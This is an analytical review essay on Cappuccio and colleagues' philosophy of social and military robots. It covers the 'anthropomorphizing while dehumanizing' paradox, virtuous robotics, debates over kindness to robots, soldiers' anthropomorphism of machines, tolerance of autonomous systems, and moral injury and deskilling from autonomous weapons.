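Manufacturers give a social robot a face, a voice and a show of affection so that its owner will care about it. They also sell it as a product that the owner can order about and throw away. Cappuccio and colleagues call this the "anthropomorphizing while dehumanizing" paradox. As robots become more humanlike and autonomous, their position looks more like a slave's, and the owner gets used to being a master.

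They even suggest that robot slaves might corrupt their masters more than human slaves did, because a human slave should at least make the master question himself. That is hard to believe, because slave owners kept control by violence against people who suffered and resisted, and a robot's owner doesn't need violence.

Cappuccio and his two colleagues reject two obvious solutions to the paradox. If designers made robots less humanlike, a child or a frail old person might not trust them. Owners who learned to treat robots with more care and respect might become too attached to dispose of them, and their greater affection could also worsen the conflict with ownership. The three leave the paradox unsolved and call for a new idea of recognition.

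Cappuccio tried to supply one in two talks. He gave *Pinocchio Doctrine* in November 2018, while the article was still under review. In Carlo Collodi's novel, Geppetto carves the puppet, but Pinocchio becomes a person only with the Blue Fairy's help, and only when he begins to care about others instead of deceiving them. Cappuccio takes the fairy to stand for empathy and social interaction. He suggests that a social robot is a "proto-creature" rather than a slave or a companion. In his account, people create it to exchange recognition with them, even if it never quite manages to, and a good creator welcomes its independence.

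In the other talk, the undated *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory*, he compares robots to works of art, which people can own without regarding them as mere tools. He would give each robot its own needs, history and personality, and let it decline some of its owner's requests.

The comparison with art helps because it shows that ownership and respect are compatible. Someone who buys a Rembrandt and burns it does wrong, though the painting feels nothing. A robot that can refuse would also address part of Cappuccio's fear, that nobody would contradict the owner. But the manufacturer would decide what the robot refuses, and the owner could presumably reset it. A unique personality would also make the robot harder to give up, which was one of the original problems.

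### Virtuous robotics

If bad habits with robots can corrupt people, good habits might improve them. Cappuccio developed this idea with Eduardo Sandoval, Omar Mubin, Mohammad Obaid and Mari Velonaki in *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?* (2021). They coined the term "virtuous robotics" for interaction with robots that is meant to help people develop morally. Cappuccio told UNSW, in *To the future*, that a robot can act as a mirror, making people notice what they are doing, or as a coach that reminds and encourages them. The robot does not have to understand ethics or make anyone's decisions. The virtues he had in mind included generosity, compassion and self-control over smoking, drinking and diet.

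One example is Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid robot that helps autistic children. The University of Hertfordshire first built it in 2005. It says "that hurts" if a child hits it and "that feels good" if the child touches it gently. Velonaki stressed that Kaspar does not replace the therapist, the family or the school.

Kaspar has a narrow task and works with adults nearby. Success with it would not show that a robot can make an adult more honest. The other evidence is also only loosely related to character. In a study that Cappuccio and colleagues describe as "decisive", children picked up recycling habits by playing with a robot, but a child can learn to sort rubbish without becoming a better person in any other respect. Sandoval thinks robots cultivate virtue better than phone apps do, though not as well as people. The only support UNSW mentions is an experiment he ran on himself with exercise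 and meditation apps.

Kaspar also teaches gentleness by saying something false, since nothing hurts it. This matters if virtue depends on seeing the world as it is.

### Can kindness to a robot be a virtue?

Cappuccio and Mubin invited Sparrow to speak at a workshop in Sydney in 2018, then published his doubts in the same special issue as their own proposal. In *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, Sparrow (2020) agrees with Cappuccio that cruelty to robots is vicious. He imagines a man who is polite to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. Sparrow thinks many people would call this racist even without knowing how the man treats human beings. But he does not admire someone who pats a robot dog every day, walks it and gives it treats.

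Sparrow explains the asymmetry in two ways. First, we judge a bungled murder attempt almost as harshly as a murder, but we give much less credit for an attempt to help that could never have worked. Kindness to a robot is such an attempt, because the robot cannot benefit. Second, virtue, unlike vice, requires practical wisdom, including some knowledge of how the world works, and a wise person would know that kindness is wasted on a machine. He allows exceptions for someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for an animal, and for someone whose fondness for dogs makes her wince when a robot dog is kicked.

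Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice, too, requires knowledge, since a person has to know what he is doing to do wrong deliberately. This is not very convincing, because Sparrow's abuser knows enough to act viciously if he enjoys pretending to hurt something. Coeckelbergh also asks who has the authority to decide what is real, and points out that powerful people have often been wrong about who deserves moral standing. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't suggest that today's robot dogs feel pleasure when given treats.

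Cappuccio's best reply is that people might learn to be kind by practising on robots, as pilots learn to fly in simulators, even if the practice is not yet real kindness. Sparrow does not deny this, because his claim is about what an act shows of a person's character now. He accepts that kindness to robots might be worth encouraging if it made people kinder to those who can benefit. Virtuous robotics can therefore still be defended against his argument if the training works. It may not work as well as a flight simulator, because kindness consists partly in noticing what someone else needs, and a robot has only the needs that its programmers have given it.

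Wang, Bartneck and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical Asymmetry in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether other people share Sparrow's intuition. They wrote 40 short stories about people's behaviour towards robots, at ten levels from very bad to very good, and asked 146 American adults to rate how virtuous the person in the story was. Participants praised kindness about as much as they condemned cruelty. On a scale from one to ten, the average rating was about 3.1 for the worst behaviour and 7.9 for the best, almost equally far from the midpoint.

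The result counts against Sparrow's impression that his intuition is widely shared, but less against his argument, which is also about how people ought to judge. The statistical test of symmetry also relied on a weak measure. It combined three questions meant to gauge how permissible each act seemed, but the answers to them barely agreed (a reliability of 0.29, where researchers usually want at least 0.7).

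### Does it change how people treat one another?

Sparrow preferred not to rest his case on the effects of robot abuse, because researchers still disagree, after decades of debate, about whether violent games and films make people violent. Cappuccio and colleagues can say, like Sparrow, that abuse reveals a bad character, but they also say that it forms one, which makes the question of effects harder for them to avoid. They admitted in 2019 that long-term experiments were lacking.

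More recent experiments have found some effects, mostly short-lived ones. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) had people work with ChatGPT on two writing and advice tasks. They told some participants to praise its answers, some to blame it, some to express anger and some to stay neutral. Everyone then wrote an email to an imaginary employee who had forgotten a critical step in testing a product. Those who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails than those who had praised it. But the researchers report no significant difference between the blame and neutral groups, so praise may have reduced hostility rather than blame increasing it. Participants also wrote the emails soon after the chats, so a passing mood could explain the result as well as a habit could.

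Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, followed 183 people for three weeks. They assigned some to talk to the chatbot Replika for at least ten minutes a day and others to play word games. Chatting had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives, for better or worse. This fits Cappuccio's view that these relationships get their influence from anthropomorphism. But participants reported the effects themselves, and they were not asked to mistreat the chatbot.

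Anthropomorphism also affects whether people object to the abuse of robots. In *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, a two-legged or a humanoid robot. Whether viewers gave the robot moral consideration depended on how humanlike it was. Some viewers, mainly the less politically progressive, judged the abuser's character, much as a virtue ethicist would.

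The most awkward findings for virtuous robotics come from Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*. In their experiments, people who saw emotional abilities in a robot or AI program credited it with more of a mind, but then saw other people as less human and were more willing to accept poor treatment of employees. Kim and McGill think that people start to put humans and machines in one category, and so come to see humans as more like machines. This effect doesn't require abuse of the robot, so a user could treat it politely and still think less of other people.

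The effect weakened when the machine had abilities that no human has. This favours making robots less like us, one of the solutions to the paradox that Cappuccio and colleagues had rejected. It also suggests that a robot coach with an expressive face could do some harm as well as good, although nobody has tested Kaspar for this.

### Robots since 2019

Cappuccio and colleagues were writing about the robots of 2019, which they described as poor at responding to people and able to offer only a stereotyped relationship. Conversational AI has since improved greatly. Many people now talk to chatbots at length about their lives, and some regard them as friends or partners. The argument does not depend on the old limitations, since a fluent robot can make its owner feel recognised more effectively than a clumsy one could.

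Their fear of perfect obedience applies less well to today's chatbots, which decline some requests and sometimes tell users that they are wrong. An owner whose chatbot sometimes refuses is less likely to become the little tyrant described in the 2019 article. But chatbots can also flatter, and an owner whose every opinion meets with approval may become vain.

They need the claim that no robot is sentient to reject robot rights, but not to show that abuse harms the abuser, which would still be true if the robot could suffer. But then the damage to the abuser's character would hardly be the main thing wrong with torturing the robot, and owning it might actually be slavery.

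## Soldiers, autonomous weapons and moral injury

In 2020 an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot in several simulated dogfights in a row. Boeing was then developing a drone to fly in formation with crewed fighters and protect them from attack. Whether the machine is an enemy or an escort, the pilot has to judge what it will do next. In *Mapping Meaning and Purpose in Human-Robot Teams*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Sandoval (2021) argue that people make this judgement much as they do about one another, by seeing goals and intentions in movement. They defend the same view in a companion paper on soldiers and anthropomorphism.

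### Reading a machine as a teammate

Cappuccio and his two colleagues distinguish implicit from explicit anthropomorphism. A soldier anthropomorphises a robot implicitly when he waits for it to notice him before he crosses its path, whatever he believes about robots, and explicitly when he calls it brave. One can occur without the other, so a technician may know that a robot feels nothing and still wince when it loses an arm.

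Some philosophers think we understand other minds by inferring beliefs and desires from behaviour. Embodied theorists think we respond more directly, through the bodily likeness that Husserl described or through practice in dealing with others. Cappuccio and colleagues prefer the embodied theories for combat, where there is little time for inference. But they keep both, with inference explaining what the technician says about the robot and the embodied response explaining the wince.

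Their best examples are bomb-disposal robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, to which soldiers gave names and genders. When one robot went back to headquarters damaged, its team asked the engineers to repair its parts rather than replace them, so that it would still be the same robot. At least one soldier risked his life to save a robot from enemy fire. These machines barely resemble a person or an animal, so likeness cannot explain much of the soldiers' attachment. Their daily dependence on the robots seems a better explanation.

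Some teams hated their robots. A Marine told the magazine Sapiens about an "obnoxious" one that kept driving itself into ditches next to suspected bombs, until the team sent it over a pressure plate and blew it up. This is also anthropomorphism, since people don't take revenge on something they see as just a faulty tool. The case suggests that armies should not equate anthropomorphism with affection.

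Cappuccio and colleagues doubt that armies could train people out of seeing purpose in machines. The tendency appears early in childhood, is probably innate, and is easily triggered, since even simple shapes moving on a screen can seem to chase or flee. They also do not think it is irrational. A soldier under fire relies on trained perception to tell whether someone is about to shoot or run, and the same perception makes him see purpose in a machine.

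Julie Carpenter, who interviewed bomb-disposal personnel, was more worried that soldiers who were fond of a robot might hesitate to use it, especially as the military moved towards robots that looked like people or animals. According to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, her interviewees said their feelings did not affect their decisions, although some had held funerals for robots.

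Cappuccio and colleagues reply that the evidence of harm is scarce and "merely anecdotal", and that monitoring and training could deal with any harm. But some experimental evidence already existed. The University of South Australia (2019) reported a simulation in which people who worked with a personified robot took more risks themselves to avoid endangering it. They achieved about as much as teams that used their robots freely, but only by working harder. The finding is close to what Carpenter feared, although people may be readier to take risks for a robot when the danger is simulated.

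Cappuccio and colleagues expect the benefits mainly in what they call "hot" scenarios, which are fast, dangerous and physical. A soldier who can direct a drone with a gesture, and see from its movements what it is about to do, has more attention left for everything else. In "cold" scenarios, such as analysing intelligence at a desk, there is time to read a display, so anthropomorphism matters less.

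They compare this with driving. An experienced driver can often tell from the way another car moves that its driver is impatient or about to turn. A self-driving vehicle trained on recordings of human drivers may give the same cues. If engineers removed these cues, soldiers driving in a convoy with autonomous vehicles might find those vehicles harder to follow.

The comparison also shows a danger, because a vehicle can drive like a person in ordinary conditions and then fail in a way that no person would. A soldier who automatically interprets its behaviour as he would a human driver's may not realise that he is doing so. Cappuccio and colleagues want designers to elicit anthropomorphism deliberately, but people's inability to stop anthropomorphising does not mean that designers should encourage it. Designers would first have to show that the cues reliably predict what the machine does. An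 enemy could also build machines that give false cues.

### Trust, acceptance and tolerance

In the 2021 paper, Cappuccio and his co-authors distinguish three attitudes that determine whether people will work with such machines. Trust is the expectation that a robot is intelligent and competent enough for its task. Acceptance depends on how likeable and credible it is as a companion and co-worker. Tolerance is how easily people give technology the authority to make decisions that only humans used to make.

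Suppose a bomb-disposal robot can decide for itself when to detonate a device near a house. The technician may trust it to do the job safely and accept it as one of the team, but still not tolerate it making that decision, because she thinks a person should.

Autonomous machines are useful partly because they do things their users did not specify, which makes them hard to trust. Cappuccio said in UNSW Canberra's *Autonomous vehicles* that "complex, intelligent behaviour is, by definition, unpredictable". He therefore thinks trusting a machine means having the right expectations of it, as one does of a colleague, rather than knowing exactly what it will do.

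*Autonomous Systems and Technology Resistance* (Cappuccio, Galliott, Eyssel and Lanteri, 2024) focuses on tolerance and redefines it as a person's resilience to the anxiety and hostility that can come from believing that autonomous machines will take over human life. Tolerance depends mostly on stories and general beliefs about these machines, whereas trust and acceptance depend on experience with a particular one. The paper's extreme example of intolerance is Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who killed people in a campaign against modern technology.

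In a milder case, a robot carries heavy parts from one end of a long airbase hangar to the other. The ground crew find it friendly and reliable, yet within weeks they almost stop using it, and some try to sabotage it. They fear that it will reduce contact between the teams at either end of the hangar and that they will lose their jobs if more robots are brought in. Some managers think it morally wrong to give a machine this responsibility. The original article described the scenario as "inspired by real circumstances", but a published correction removed those words and called the scenario a thought experiment.

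The correction matters because much of the argument depends on the example. A thought experiment can show that it makes sense to trust and like a machine while opposing its use, but not that people often do so. The crew's reasons also fit the new definition badly, because a worker who thinks that more robots in the hangar would threaten her job may be making a sensible guess about her employer, without relying on any story about machines in general.

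To measure tolerance, Cappuccio and colleagues propose a questionnaire about five worries: disruption of people's way of life, disruption of social and political practices, redundancy, loss of authority, and loss of human uniqueness. People rate their agreement with statements on a scale from 0 to 4, and researchers add up the scores. A second questionnaire covers the feelings and wishes that may result, which the authors call "Autonomy Estrangement". Both questionnaires and the authors' hypotheses are drafts for other researchers to test. One hypothesis is that intolerance of machines shares a root with racism, and another is that education might prevent people from becoming intolerant of machines.

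They say the scale is neutral because it records how strongly people hold a belief, not whether the belief is justified. They concede that low tolerance would be reasonable if robots really were taking over. But their vocabulary is hardly neutral, and they spend much more time on prejudice and paranoia than on good reasons for refusal. This is a particular problem for armed forces. An officer who believes that only a human being should decide to kill would probably score low on tolerance, yet that belief is one of the main moral objections to autonomous weapons. A commander could easily mistake the officer's moral concern about the weapon for a fault in the officer.

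The authors recognise that workers and the people who buy the machines have different interests, and they offer tolerance as a way to show this difference. Lanteri, Cappuccio and colleagues later presented the idea to managers on a London School of Economics blog and suggested steps for addressing employees' concerns. Using the questionnaire to address concerns is better than using it to screen people, provided that managers are willing to find that the employees are right.

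### A duty to replace soldiers?

Moral injury is the lasting harm a person suffers from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something they believe is deeply wrong. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay coined the term after treating Vietnam veterans, and used it for cases where someone in authority betrays what is right. Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder, but fear is central to that disorder, while moral injury mainly involves guilt, shame and loss of trust. Litz (2025), who led the 2009 paper that gave the field its most influential definition, calls the science "immature" in *Moral injury*.

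In *A Taste of Armageddon* (2022), Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar consider whether armed forces have a duty to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons to prevent the moral injury that killing can cause. The philosopher Bradley Strawser had argued for a similar duty in 2010, based on physical danger. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he held that there is a duty to protect people from harm when they are doing something justified, and therefore a duty to use drones. The 2022 paper takes its title from a *Star Trek* episode in which two planets fight a war by computer and the listed casualties walk into machines that kill them, a system so orderly that neither side has much reason to end the war.

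They use virtue ethics and treat moral injury as a deterioration of character, which just societies are committed to preventing. They first ask whether autonomous weapons can reduce the risk of moral injury, and whether the weapons do so better than similar measures. They then ask whether using the weapons for this purpose is ethically desirable, or has implications that make it unacceptable even if it works.

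Autonomous weapons could help only with moral injuries that come from killing. They would not help a soldier whose commander lied about the reason for an attack, the kind of case Shay describes. Physical distance also does not seem to protect people much. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber found no significant difference in mental health diagnoses between US Air Force drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft, though they counted conditions such as depression and anxiety, not moral injury. Their finding is evidence against the idea that distance is enough. Because drone pilots still decide to fire, it does not show whether also removing that decision would help.

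The second part concerns moral deskilling, the loss of practical moral ability when machines take over the tasks in which people exercised it. Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher of technology, developed the idea by analogy with machinists and artisans whose skills lost their value when factories automated. A soldier learns restraint partly by having to practise it, for instance by holding fire until he is sure that a figure on a roof is armed. If a machine makes these decisions, later soldiers may never learn it. Cappuccio and colleagues therefore compare the risk to character from taking part in killing with the opposite risk from no longer having to decide whether to kill.

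Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, regards deskilling as a tangible threat because soldiers normally acquire military virtues through repetition on the job. Rebera and Wood reported in 2025 that some scholars go further and suggest that drones and autonomous weapons disrupt the morality of war so much that its ethics should rely less on virtues and more on rules. *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, published in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, challenges the concept of deskilling itself, partly on the ground that people who use it confuse the soldier with the warrior.

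The extent of deskilling depends on which tasks machines take over. Soldiers also practise restraint at checkpoints, with prisoners and among civilians, and a weapon that only intercepts missiles would not reduce that practice. Deskilling is a greater danger if machines begin to direct people. Sparrow and Adam Henschke predicted in 2023 that AI would more often command teams of humans than the reverse, and soldiers in such a team would make few decisions themselves.

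Moral injury harms soldiers, whereas a force without moral skill is most dangerous to the civilians around it. An army that accepted deskilling to protect its own members would shift some of the risk onto civilians, who never agreed to bear it. This seems a stronger objection to the supposed duty than the loss of military virtue in itself.

Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar examine the proposal that replacing soldiers is ethically imperative because it will minimise moral injury. They find "problematic trade-offs for the cultivation of military virtue" in it. Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, attributes this view to them, which is hard to reconcile with their emphasis on the trade-offs.

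### Responsibility for what the machine does

Jonathan Alexander is a US Navy chaplain and former infantry officer. His argument is a serious challenge to the hope that autonomous weapons would prevent moral injury. He thinks soldiers may become morally "enmeshed" with the machines they deploy and feel responsible for what those machines do, especially if one breaks the laws of war.

He offers three reasons. The first comes from Bruno Latour, a French sociologist who held that people and tools form a single "collective" when they act together. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee and a stick together reach a banana. This reason is the weakest of the three, because describing an action as joint does not show who will feel guilty about it.

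Alexander also draws on Cappuccio's work with Galliott and Sandoval, including their stories about soldiers who mourned robots. If soldiers see a weapon as a teammate, they may feel implicated in what it does. But people can also blame teammates, so anthropomorphism might equally help soldiers blame the robot.

The third reason is moral luck. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we expect him to feel terrible, and we would think less of him if he drove on unconcerned. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon that then kills a family is in a similar position, but is more obviously connected to the deaths, since the purpose of launching a weapon is to kill. Alexander compares this person to a commander who feels responsible when a Marine commits a crime on patrol.

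Galliott had anticipated part of this in 2018, when he suggested that autonomous systems might morally injure operators by limiting their power to ensure that lethal force accorded with their values. Giving up the decision to use lethal force can therefore cause distress as well as relieve it.

None of this shows that autonomous weapons would cause more moral injury than they prevented. One operator might suffer after a machine's mistake, while a whole platoon avoided having to kill anyone. Alexander acknowledges that the only data so far come from drone crews. But he does establish that an army cannot assume autonomous weapons would reduce moral injury. He recommends more ethical training for people who use them, which would also be a sensible precaution against deskilling.

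### Moral injury as a wound of character

The lorry driver's case also raises a difficulty for the claim that moral injury is a deterioration of character, because his distress is a sign that his character is sound. A veteran who cannot forgive himself for shooting a child may likewise be suffering because his conscience works, and telling him that he has become a worse person would be cruel as well as inaccurate. The claim fits other veterans better, such as those who grow callous or can no longer trust anyone.

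Cappuccio returned to the subject as sole author in 2025 with *The invisible (yet real) wounds of character*, in which he moves towards an enactivist approach. In an abstract listed by the Dutch trauma centre ARQ (2025), he describes moral injury as a syndrome with ethics "built into its definition". A therapist who thinks a veteran's guilt is excessive has already made a judgement about what the veteran did, whereas a doctor can diagnose a broken leg without judging the patient's conduct.

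The emphasis on character remains from 2022, but enactivism offers a different account of the injury. Many clinicians explain moral injury as a conflict between an event and a person's fixed moral beliefs. For an enactivist, it would lie in the person's damaged ability to deal with other people and find meaning in what he does. A veteran might still believe everything he believed before the war and be unable to sit through a family dinner. On this view, correcting his beliefs would not be enough, and he would probably need to take part in ordinary life again to recover.

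Other writers have proposed similar accounts. *Where do moral injuries come from?* criticises the belief-based account and proposes a relational one. In *Moral Injury, Moral Identity and Warfighting*, Miller describes moral injury as damage to a moral identity made up of what a person deeply cares about. His account more easily explains the case of the guilty veteran, who is in pain because he still cares.

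An enactivist account would also make it harder to argue that autonomous weapons protect soldiers from moral injury. If character depends on a person's ongoing interaction with the world, then the machines soldiers work with help shape their character, as does knowing what those machines do after they launch them.

### Military funding and cultural attitudes

Armed forces paid for much of this work. The US Air Force Office of Scientific Research funded *A Taste of Armageddon*. It also supported the papers on human-robot teams, as did the Australian government and the Pentagon's social science programme, the Minerva Initiative. These funders have an interest in getting soldiers to work with autonomous systems, and the papers on teams overstate the evidence for the benefits of anthropomorphism. The work on moral injury shows less sign of such influence, since it presents a list of trade-offs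 rather than a duty to automate killing, which would have been more convenient for an air force.

Cappuccio also has Defence funding for a project on cultural attitudes to autonomy. As part of the project, he organised a conference in Canberra in November 2023 that brought critics of autonomous weapons together with companies that make arms and software. An article on East Asian attitudes followed in 2026.

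Comparing cultures is a natural way to test the idea of tolerance. If general stories about machines shape people's attitudes, countries with friendlier stories should be more willing to use the machines. But South Koreans might support an autonomous gun on their northern border because they fear an invasion, whatever they think of robots. A researcher could separate these two explanations by also asking about a machine with no military use, such as a robot that helps in a nursing home.
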